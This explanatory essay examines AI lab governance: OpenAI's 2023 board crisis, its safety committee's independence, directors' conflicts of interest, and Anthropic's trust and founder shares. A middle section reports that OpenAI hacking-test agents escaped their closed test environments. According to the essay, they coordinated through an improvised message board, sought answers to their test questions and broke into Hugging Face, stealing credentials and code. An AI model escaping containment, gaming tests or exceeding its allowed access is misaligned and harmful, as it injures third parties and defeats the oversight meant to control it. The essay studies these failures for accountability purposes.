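In their letter, employees accused the directors of lacking the competence to oversee OpenAI and rejected the claim that the company was moving too fast without considering safety. Many employees had a great deal of money at risk, but the letter did not present the dispute as one about money.

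*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes a deal that let employees sell shares to the investment firm Thrive Capital. It closed in February 2024 and valued OpenAI at $80 billion, about 2.8 times the $29 billion of the previous year. During the crisis, outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considering marking OpenAI's equity down to zero. Employees who had hoped to sell shares that winter therefore had a strong financial reason to want Altman back.

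Employees may also have signed because they admired Altman, resented how the board treated him, or saw that their colleagues had signed. An employee could have had all of these motives, and the letter can't show which mattered most.

The letter asked for two new lead independent directors and named Taylor, who became chair, as one of them. People with a financial interest in OpenAI thus helped choose the person who would oversee it, which is an unusual way to appoint the chair of a charity whose board is supposed to resist pressure for profit. That doesn't make Taylor their agent, and Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's independence.

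### Microsoft and the other investors

A threat to resign works only if people have somewhere to go. Within 24 hours of the firing, Microsoft had finished the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and many of their colleagues, according to The American Bazaar. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that the company estimated the cost at nearly $25 billion.

Toner said this offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. It made the employees' threat more credible and gave Altman more leverage, she testified, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI*. The directors might therefore have given in even if they still thought they were right. If the staff moved to Microsoft, they would go on building the same kind of AI at a company the nonprofit did not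 control, and the board would be left in charge of an organisation with hardly any staff.

Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, and its planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). It also supplied the data centers on which OpenAI trained and ran its models. Microsoft in turn had taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI" for technology, Nadella testified, according to GeekWire. Microsoft therefore had good reason to prefer a working OpenAI to an expensive rescue of OpenAI's staff.

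Microsoft also influenced who would join the new board. Nadella acknowledged that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. They vetoed at least two, and one of the 14 later joined. Nadella described Microsoft's input as suggestions. Because Microsoft had no board seat and therefore no vote to give up, OpenAI's rule on directors' stakes could not limit its influence.

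The venture investors had less power. Mathews reported at the time that they had bought their shares from employees and had no board seats. Thrive led a campaign for Altman's return, but investors could not give the directors orders. The investors' main leverage was probably over employees, who would be left with shares they had expected to sell if an investor backed out of a purchase.

### A decision without a public case

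The board's announcement gave no example of Altman's lack of candor. Microsoft learned of the firing only minutes before the public did, and Nadella testified that he "never got clarity" about the reasons. The directors therefore asked their largest investor and hundreds of employees to accept a costly decision on trust.

An exchange with executives made things worse. They told the board that OpenAI would collapse without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. This is a defensible position for a nonprofit, since OpenAI had warned investors that they might lose everything. But the employees had no evidence of a danger serious enough to justify destroying the company. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but did not think OpenAI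 was in them.

It isn't clear why the directors said so little. They may have wanted to protect Murati and others who had supplied evidence, or their lawyers may have advised silence. Sutskever told the court that the board had rushed, lacked experience and accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good". He shares responsibility for the rush because he pushed for Altman's removal and wrote the memo behind it.

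A fuller explanation from the board might not have satisfied employees who stood to lose money, but it could have given undecided employees a reason to wait. It might also have made it harder for Microsoft to offer Altman a job within three days.

### Was it a safety decision?

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's firing. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, it found that the directors fired Altman because they had lost trust in him, and that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. The directors had expected his removal to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilize the company.

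The firm criticized the old board for acting quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. It concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, both owed their seats to the agreement that brought Altman back. OpenAI also published only a summary, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) notes, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers weighed the evidence. Even so, some of the findings seem to support the old board. The review confirmed that the board's public statement had accurately described its reasons, and Taylor said the review had found that the directors acted in good faith.

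Two of those directors, Toner and McCauley (2024), describe the firing differently. In *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board*, they conclude from their experience that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit. They wrote that Altman's behavior had undermined the board's oversight of important decisions and internal safety protocols. Sutskever similarly said at the trial that Altman's conduct was not conducive to any grand goal, including creating safe artificial general intelligence.

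Their evidence includes the launches and approvals that directors said management had kept from them or misdescribed. Some of it is weak. In a memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying about a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, but he later admitted he didn't know whether the model had gone through that review.

The two accounts can both be true. WilmerHale's finding rules out concern about a particular product as the cause. Toner and McCauley claim that the board could not oversee safety while it distrusted the person who supplied its information. Similarly, a hospital board that fires a director for hiding records may be acting on a risk to patients' safety without having a particular operation in mind.

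The dismissal was a decision about who would run OpenAI. It was not a safety decision in the narrow sense, since it did not change how the company tested or released any model. The directors could reasonably see it as necessary for safety, but they had not shown that any model was unsafe.

### Testing the "Amoral Drift" argument

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the phrase "amoral drift" to describe how public companies shed their social commitments. A shareholder who dislikes pollution may still sell to a buyer who plans to pollute, because one small holding is unlikely to decide whether the takeover succeeds. Boards that fear such a takeover then choose the dirtier and more profitable course themselves.

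The *Harvard Law Review* chapter applies this idea to private AI labs. OpenAI and Anthropic shielded their boards from shareholders but paid employees and technology suppliers partly in equity. These groups, which the chapter calls "superstakeholders", gain from profit as shareholders do, but they can also cripple the company by withdrawing their labor or computing power. According to the chapter, employees who earn only a salary would prefer safer choices, because they would lose their jobs if a gamble failed and gain little if it succeeded.

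In November 2023, the people with the most power over OpenAI had a claim on its profits, and they got the chief executive they wanted. But the chapter's account of their motives is, as it acknowledges, speculative, and other explanations fit the events nearly as well. Employees paid only a salary would also have opposed a decision that their managers said would destroy the company. By the chapter's own reasoning, they would have wanted stability, which that week meant bringing Altman back.

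Comparing employees with more and less equity would better test whether money motivated them to sign the letter. If those with less equity had signed less often, that would suggest it did. But more than nine in ten employees signed, which leaves few non-signers to compare, and no public list shows how much equity each employee held.

Equity gave employees a reason to want Altman back, but they had power because they were hard to replace and Microsoft wanted to hire them. Equity probably made the revolt larger and faster, but employees could still have threatened to leave if OpenAI had paid them entirely in cash.

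It is also uncertain how far the reversal itself moved OpenAI toward profit. Fan and Nguyen argue that it weakened safety oversight by showing that business pressure could override the board. Fried and Reiter, who think such boards can do too much as well as too little, note that Sutskever, Murati and other safety-minded researchers eventually left. But the reversal may not fully explain these departures. Sutskever testified that he left because he had a big new vision that suited a new company better.

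### Would a delayed release provoke the same revolt?

The revolt at OpenAI doesn't show that staff would revolt against every cautious decision, because it followed one unusually provocative decision at one company. The board removed a popular founder without warning while employees were hoping to sell shares and a rich partner was ready to hire them all. A three-month delay to a model would threaten far less of their wealth and give them no ousted leader to follow.

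One case cannot show which pressure was decisive. The employees' threat and Microsoft's offer strengthened each other, and the board's silence strengthened both. If the board had briefed Microsoft, published examples to support its decision and had a permanent successor ready, it might have succeeded, or it might only have delayed the reversal.

The case shows that excluding interested directors from a decision does not make it secure, because investors and employees can overturn it without having a vote.

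Three of the four directors who dismissed Altman lost their seats within a week. Knowing this, a later director who wants to halt a release may settle for a milder safeguard without proposing the halt, and outsiders would never see that decision.

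## Has OpenAI's safety committee acted independently since 2025?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has shown some independence over releases. Its chair testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested delays and met no resistance. But there is no public evidence that anyone consulted the committee before the July 2026 test in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. As far as outsiders can tell, employees made the decisions that preceded the break-in, so there was no vote from which a director could have been recused.

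### Who sits on the committee

When OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024, its members included Sam Altman, whose own decisions it would review (OpenAI, 2024). After he left in September 2024, it had four members, chaired by Zico Kolter. Paul Christiano joined them in September 2026.

Three of the committee's five members, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, sit on the boards of both the Foundation and the company. The other two, Kolter and Christiano, sit only on the Foundation's board and observe the company's without a vote. All five must consider only the mission when they act for the committee. But the three who sit on both boards also oversee the company's commercial plans, and someone who has approved a plan to sell a model may find it harder to hold that model back. If all three recused themselves, Kolter and Christiano would have to decide alone.

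The committee seems to have little staff support. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast interview recorded a week after the October 2025 restructuring, describes the members as part-time volunteers with no permanent staff. The guest, lawyer Tyler Whitmer, thought they could be quite a good team, but said leaving the work to four volunteers would be "a big failure mode". Ten months later, a Not For Private Gain (2026) review that Whitmer co-wrote found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people for its grantmaking. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the nonprofit hired more staff during 2026, but the new staff may not work on oversight.

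The 2025 agreements require the company to provide people and resources to the nonprofit, so company employees may be helping the committee without any announcement. The contract that covers this support is not public. Borrowed employees could be useful, but if they still report to the company's managers, they are badly placed to check on those managers.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain cites this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders are neglecting the nonprofit's oversight role. That may read too much into his answer, because he was asked whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, and even the nonprofit's critics don't expect it to do that research.

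### Two delays and no pushback

Not For Private Gain quotes a transcript of Kolter's testimony on May 12, 2026, in which he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models many other times by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority.

This is the best public evidence that the committee does more than approve what managers bring it. The phrase "final review" also suggests that the committee often examines models before release, which OpenAI's published procedure allows but does not require. If missing data can delay a launch, managers have a good reason to bring complete evidence the first time.

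Still, the testimony leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the committee's independence. The public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or because of what risk. A three-day wait for a test to finish would be much weaker evidence of independence than a three-month delay that let a rival launch first. Kolter has chaired the committee since September 2024, so one or both requests may have come before the 2025 agreements. He testified under oath, but he was describing his own committee's work in a lawsuit against OpenAI.

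The lack of pushback is hard to interpret. Managers may respect the committee's authority, or the committee may have asked only for delays that mattered little to them. Oracle's committee showed its independence in the NetSuite purchase by acting against Larry Ellison's financial interest. There is no publicly known case of the SSC similarly overruling managers who wanted to go ahead, though it may never have needed to.

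### Eight weeks of warnings

Hugging Face is an online platform where people publish AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including a research model that it never intended to release. The models were agents that could carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. OpenAI had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure what they could do, and relied on closed test environments to contain them.

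The agents escaped onto the internet, looked for answers to their test questions and broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they took credentials and private code. Around 700 agents took part in the attack, according to Not For Private Gain.

OpenAI published its findings on August 26. The dates below come from its technical report and its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

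| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Not public |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that an intruder had gained control of an internal service | They took the service offline and closed the gaps they knew about |
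| July 7 | No new warning | They resumed the hacking tests |
| July 19 | A security alert flagged unusual activity | They began stopping the tests and investigating |
| July 20 | They linked the activity to a break-in that Hugging Face had disclosed on July 16 | They told Hugging Face, and OpenAI went public the next day |

The main break-in lasted from July 11 to July 13. OpenAI learned a week after it ended that its own models were responsible. A team had first seen the agents misbehaving about eight weeks before that discovery.

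OpenAI and its critics largely agree on these facts but disagree about what the staff should have understood. OpenAI says that the message board's wider significance was not yet clear in early July, and that the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know the board existed. It accepts that, in hindsight, some early signs could have led to a faster response. Not For Private Gain argues that the break-in was foreseeable and avoidable. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on, and CyberScoop notes that the test continued after the June alert.

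The critics' case is stronger for June 27 than for late May. In May, a team had seen some strange behavior, which is probably common when a lab trains new models. By June 27, the responders had worked out that agents were passing messages through an internal service and using it to move around the network. Eight days later, the leaders dealing with the next incident still didn't know about the messages. When the tests resumed on July 7, those leaders probably thought they had fixed an ordinary security flaw.

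### Did anyone ask the committee?

In September, Not For Private Gain wrote that it did not know whether the committee had played any part in these events, or whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. OpenAI's timeline suggests some likely answers.

The committee probably heard nothing about the message board in May or June. If the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about it on July 5, part-time directors probably did not either. The failure to consult the committee on June 27 is defensible, because on-call staff deal with many alerts and no board committee could usefully review each one.

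OpenAI's conduct from July 5 to July 7 is harder to excuse. It had just found that an intruder had taken control of one of its internal services during a test of its models' hacking skills, and it restarted such tests within two days. A committee that oversees security practices could reasonably expect a call before the restart. The timeline doesn't include who decided to restart. Even if someone had called Kolter, he might have heard only that staff had found and fixed a flaw, because OpenAI's leaders did not know the rest.

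The first public sign of the committee's involvement came after the disclosure, when a spokesperson said on July 24 that OpenAI was conducting a review with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

The committee may have heard so little because its known work concerns releases. OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the attack, so that model might never have come up for a final review. The committee's formal role is wider and includes safety practices during development. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also covers models used only inside the company. But Not For Private Gain points out that the newer Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI can be fined for breaking in California, deals mostly with models the company makes available to others.

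The committee's role in the review creates a separate conflict of interest, because a thorough review would examine whether the committee had demanded enough information before July. Someone else should have overseen at least that part.

OpenAI brought in two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research. But it asked them to examine only July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes much of the agents' behavior, the groups' main subject, but excludes the May sighting, the June alert and the July 5 response, which matter most for judging the company's oversight. In late August, OpenAI was still reviewing how its staff had handled the warnings.

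Models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems during tests, so a weak committee can't be the whole explanation. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case arguably the most serious, partly because its staff found the problem early but failed to fix it properly.

### Releasing Astra after the break-in

OpenAI's next major model, Astra, was a more direct test of the committee. In August, OpenAI determined that Astra might have "critical" hacking abilities, the level at which its Preparedness Framework calls for halting further development. It paused many training and testing jobs until it could move them to more secure systems. On August 28 it restarted its largest training run, and it released Astra in early September.

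Not For Private Gain objected that the Preparedness Framework still had no safeguard standards for models at the critical level. OpenAI had planned to write those standards before any model reached that level, but in the critics' view it was improvising safeguards for a model it already had. In August, OpenAI had promised to update the framework in light of the break-in.

The committee has the final say on releases such as Astra's, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article that draws on TechCrunch's reporting. If so, it allowed the release less than seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, perhaps for good reasons. The committee may have pressed for the pause, which was probably expensive, but it may also have accepted a schedule that managers had already chosen. Kolter had not commented publicly on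 the incidents by then, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of its approach to safety.

### Directors whose companies buy from OpenAI

On July 21, the day it disclosed the break-in, OpenAI announced two new dual-board directors. David Vélez runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince runs BNY, an American bank that looks after other institutions' assets. In *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, Dina (2026) interpreted the appointments as preparation for a stock market listing. Both banks are OpenAI customers, and OpenAI profiles them on its website.

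According to Not For Private Gain, six of the ten Foundation directors then serving had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Besides Vélez and Vince, they are Altman, who has investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers; Taylor, whose startup Sierra builds chatbots on OpenAI's models; D'Angelo, whose company Quora is a major customer; and Adebayo Ogunlesi, whose investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers. OpenAI describes every Foundation director except Altman as independent.

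All six sit on the company's nine-member board. If each of these ties disqualified a director, only Nakasone, Seligman and Sue Desmond-Hellmann would count as independent, and OpenAI would be breaking its promise of an independent majority. But the ties differ in strength. A startup built on OpenAI's models depends on the company much more than a large bank does, since the bank can probably change AI suppliers and has its own reasons to want a safe product. If only Altman, Taylor and D'Angelo were disqualified, six of the nine directors would count as independent. The board decides which ties disqualify a director, and it hasn't published its standard.

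The committee looks better than the company's board in this respect, because D'Angelo is the only one of the six on the committee. He should probably recuse himself from its decisions on models that Quora is waiting to offer its users. Whether he does is not public.

### What has changed since September

Not For Private Gain assessed OpenAI's compliance with 20 commitments from the 2025 agreements. It rated five as met and presumed that OpenAI was keeping eight more, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. The table shows six of the remaining seven and where each stood three months later.

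| Commitment | Critics' rating in September 2026 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Directors consider only the mission in safety decisions | Potentially noncompliant | Still no public record of their reasons |
| The company gives the nonprofit enough people and resources | Potentially noncompliant | The Foundation has more staff, but their role in oversight is unclear |
| Most company directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant | No published standard |
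| The company has a conflict policy and three committees of independent directors | Uncertain | Policy apparently still unpublished |
| A second director serves only on the nonprofit's board | To be determined | Probably met |
| The company publishes a report on its mission at least once a year | To be determined | No report appears to be public |

Christiano's arrival is the clearest improvement, because a committee that wanted to avoid hard questions would be unlikely to choose him. He helped develop a standard method of training AI models on people's feedback, and from 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In his statement on joining, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the chance of a catastrophe of this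 kind at about 4% over the next year and 15% over three years.

He may also have ties to some of the people he now oversees, and research on company boards suggests such ties can make a director more lenient. The OpenAI Foundation's announcement doesn't mention whether he owns any stock from his time at OpenAI. His expertise may persuade the other members, but he has only one of the five votes.

Christiano's appointment has also led to an unusually broad recusal at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests advanced models, where he is a senior adviser. He will step aside there from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations, which would include those of OpenAI's competitors. This properly addresses a standing conflict of interest, but it takes an expert away from the government's testing work.

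Christiano probably also fulfills the promise of a second nonprofit-only director by October 28, 2026, although California's version of the promise is ambiguously worded. In early November, OpenAI's page on its structure still described a future change in which a Foundation director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board. None of the directors who serve on both boards appears to have done so, which means OpenAI has added an independent director without reducing the overlap between its boards.

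The annual report could answer many of the questions above. Not For Private Gain wants it to explain what the committee knew before the break-in, when it has delayed models and what staff it has. Read strictly, the agreements require the first report within a year of the restructuring, although "at least annually" may allow a later date. The Foundation's tax filing is available, but the details reported from it are financial, including a valuation of its holdings in the company at $167 billion at the end of 2025.

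The California Attorney General may learn more than the public. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the office subpoenaed OpenAI around the start of October as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents. By then OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations to misbehavior by its agents. It had also reportedly known for months that its agents had taken over a German wiki site, and had not disclosed this before independent researchers did. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had a say in withholding that information.

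### Three dismissed researchers

At about the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It told the Wall Street Journal that they had broken its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". They allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

The researchers replied in a letter to the SSC and two other bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press and say they worked with outsiders only as their jobs required. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and they say OpenAI was developing its rules as it went along at the time. Wang accidentally opened a sensitive message in an executive's email, which she could still access because of earlier recruiting work, and says she reported it within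 minutes.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. A company can have good reasons to dismiss people for sharing secrets, even with a group that works on safety. Outsiders also don't know whether OpenAI consulted the committee, and it is unclear whether dismissing safety staff counts as a "safety and security issue" under the agreements.

The dismissals could still make the committee less well informed. Balesni had discussed some of his work directly with board members, so at least one researcher could reach directors without relying on a manager's summary. Korbak and colleagues, who have an interest in presenting their dismissal as a threat to safety, warn that their former coworkers are now afraid to speak. The worry is plausible because an employee who isn't sure which conversations are allowed may avoid talking to directors as well as outsiders.

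A legal expert quoted by Nolan says California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or raise concerns inside their company, but not those who go to private outsiders. A report to the SSC would probably count as internal, although the committee belongs to the Foundation and the researchers worked for the company. OpenAI could remove that doubt by telling staff they may contact the committee directly.

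In November, OpenAI announced another possible source of information. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how staff from four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. Altman had promised outside researchers access like an employee's. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appears much more restrictive, and many safety researchers think it falls far short of the promise.

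### Where recusal could have helped

Recusal may already have helped protect decisions about model releases. Altman's removal from the committee in 2024 works like a permanent recusal, and the committee has since delayed models. Nobody can show that it would have acted differently with him there, but employees and other directors would probably have found it harder to question a launch in front of the chief executive.

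Recusal could also improve the board's decisions about independence, because a director whose company buys from OpenAI should not vote on whether that relationship compromises his judgment. But if all six directors with commercial ties stepped aside, the remaining three would have to decide whether the other six were independent.

D'Angelo was the only obvious candidate for recusal on the committee for the Astra release. Christiano had not yet joined, so three members would have remained. D'Angelo's recusal might have changed the result of a close vote, but there is no sign that the committee held a close vote, or any vote.

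Recusal could not have prevented the missed warnings before the Hugging Face break-in. The on-call staff who let the test continue in June were not directors, and there is no evidence that any of them acted for money. The people who restarted the tests in July lacked information their colleagues had. If the restart had needed the committee's approval, its members could at least have asked whether anyone had seen the agents do this before.

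## Does it help to have directors chosen by people with no stake?

Recusal deals with one decision at a time, and only after someone has identified a conflict. Anthropic relies more on how its directors are chosen. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no stake in the company, elect a majority of the directors, which could affect every decision the board makes. This probably makes the board more independent, but the trustees rarely decide on releases themselves. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, mainly makes those decisions, and he owns stock worth roughly $20 billion.

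### What the trustees can do

The trust holds a single "Class T" share, which pays nothing but lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. In *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft of the prospectus for its November stock market listing, Anthropic describes the trustees, but not the directors they elect, as "financially disinterested".

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023, and trustees now elect their own successors. Trustees serve one-year terms, so they must regularly decide whether to keep a colleague. They must also consult the directors and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, about new trustees, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped design the arrangement. Amodei therefore has a say, but no vote, in choosing the people who elect most of his board.

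Trustees can request any information or resources reasonably suited to their task. Anthropic can refuse in order to protect customers' secrets, or when the cost would clearly exceed the benefit. The right to make requests is strong on paper, but trustees have to know what to ask for. Anthropic must also warn the trust before taking certain major steps. loops gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the shares.

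Anthropic's prospectus rules out any trustee authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). When Anthropic announced the trust, it expected the trustees to leave ordinary commercial decisions alone and focus on extreme risks. For example, they might make sure the company's leaders had incentives to test future models for catastrophic dangers instead of racing to be first.

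Few people could sue the trustees for neglecting this job. The trust exists for a purpose and has no named beneficiaries. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that outside investors can enforce its terms only if they hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected in October, those shares would probably be worth about $100 billion, even excluding non-voting stock. The company, the trustees and the founders' holding company can also enforce the terms.

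### Who sits on the trust and the board

In July 2026, Anthropic (2026) described the trustees as independent of its management and investors. Four trustees were serving that October, with one seat empty. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair and the only original trustee left. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, joined in July, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined in October.

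Two of the first trustees resigned over actual or possible conflicts of interest. Jason Matheny, who then ran the research organisation RAND, left in December 2023 because RAND's policy work might have conflicted with his role as a trustee. Paul Christiano left in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at a US government institute, and has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Both conflicts would have lasted, so resigning made more sense than repeated recusal. But the trust lost two people who knew a great deal about AI risk.

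A third departure is more awkward for the trust. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job influenced his work as a trustee. But a ban on owning stock does not prevent the conflict of interest that arises when a trustee hopes to work for the company.

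The directors the trust has elected come mostly from business. In October they included Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The third, loops infers by elimination, was Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The other directors were Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president and the chair of its board; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected.

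Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust a good governance body, not an AI safety body, and its membership supports that view. Trustees don't need to be machine-learning experts to choose good directors, and Bernanke has publicly recommended a book on the danger that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. But if neither the trustees nor the directors they choose can judge a safety report, they will depend on the company's staff to interpret it.

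### The founders' share

The stock market listing gave Anthropic's seven co-founders their own special "Class F" share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters not reserved for the trust, including the election of the other three directors. Before the listing, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the aim was to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders, and that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes.

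A company owned by the founders holds the share. If a majority of them can't agree on how to use it, its votes follow those of the ordinary "Class A" shares. The share disappears once the company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust could become more powerful as the founders leave.

The founders also own ordinary stock, which Lichtenberg puts at about 240 million Class A shares each. He also reports that 846.8 million shares, which Anthropic placed in a charitable fund, make up about 5% of the company. These figures imply that each founder owns about 1.4% of Anthropic, or $21 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. If a three-month delay to a model cut the share price by 4%, as in the earlier example, Dario Amodei would lose about $850 million on paper.

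Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. The pledges weaken the personal motive, but at the same valuation each founder would keep about $4 billion and might care how much the donated equity could do for charity. Giving away shares would not reduce the votes attached to the founders' special share. According to Rijo (2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*), Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities.

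The two special shares divide the board's seven seats, giving the trust four and the founders three. The trust's directors can outvote the founders' directors if all four agree, while the founders are guaranteed representation on the board. Sharma adds that one of the trust's seats carries extra approval requirements. If someone else can block the trust's choice for that seat, the trust can freely choose only three of the seven directors.

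Because the trust alone elects most of Anthropic's board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and does not require it to have an independent nominating committee. Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. OpenAI's 2025 agreements, by contrast, reserve its nominating committee for independent directors.

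### When recusal hands the decision to the chief executive

A four-to-three majority becomes a tie if one of the four is missing. Jay Kreps, whom the trust had elected in 2024, left the board in May 2026. His departure left three directors elected by the trust and three others, and his seat was still empty in October. loops presumes that he had a conflict of interest.

According to loops, the company's certificate at that time let the chief executive break a tied vote if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in it. The table applies that rule to a hypothetical vote in which the directors elected by the trust want to delay a release and the others want to go ahead.

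| Who takes part | Votes to delay | Votes to release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven directors | 4 | 3 | Delay |
| One trust-elected director is missing or recused | 3 | 3 | The chief executive decides |
| One trust-elected director is missing, and both Amodeis are recused | 3 | 1 | Delay |

Recusal could weaken the trust. If a director it elected steps aside because her company is about to buy the model, the board could tie, leaving Dario Amodei to decide. His $21 billion of stock probably wouldn't disqualify him, since Delaware law does not treat shares alone as a conflict when directors balance profit against public benefit.

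Directors don't always vote in blocs, and the tie-break may have changed because Anthropic planned to replace the certificate when it listed its shares. But a bare majority is fragile under any rule that lets the other side win ties.

The exception for a conflicted chief executive is a limited form of recusal. American securities rules also require a listed company to describe how it reviews deals with its own directors, which covers many conflicts of interest in transactions. They don't require directors who own stock to step aside when the board considers whether to release a model.

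### Who decides on a release

Before each release, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team studies whether the model could help people carry out cyberattacks. The company then decides case by case whether to delay the model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. A board committee on safety and risk, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell, helps oversee this work.

Managers usually make the final judgment. Sharma reports that under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main policy on severe risks, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether the resulting plans can go ahead. The chief executive is a founder with a very large stake, and the officer works for the company. OpenAI's policy also leaves release decisions to its chief executive, but its safety committee has explicit power to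 halt a release.

Anthropic's policy gives the trustees a direct say in one situation. Managers sometimes argue that a model adds relatively little risk because other companies' AI already creates much the same danger. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on that argument, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report. Suppose managers want to release a model that could help people find security flaws, arguing that a rival already sells one nearly as good. The trustees, who own no stock, would have to approve the risk report along with the board.

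This is a real safeguard against an argument that a lab in a race will find tempting, but it depends on how managers make their case. If they conclude that the model's own protections are sufficient, they don't need the trust's approval, even if the rival's model influenced their thinking. Someone also has to decide when a report relies "heavily" on the comparison. Sharma asks who makes sure that managers get the approvals before they proceed, and how the company would settle a disagreement among management, the board and the trust.

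The board could presumably overrule the chief executive on any release, as most boards can, but it is less clear when he must ask the board first. On the day of the listing, law professor Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power*, that he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board on such decisions. Without one, a cautious majority could hear about a release too late to stop it.

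### Is the trust powerless?

For three years, critics argued that the trust might have little real power, mainly because investors could remove it. Anthropic had disclosed in 2023 that sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, but it did not say how large. The critics pointed out that investors might never have to do this, because trustees who feared losing their powers might avoid upsetting investors.

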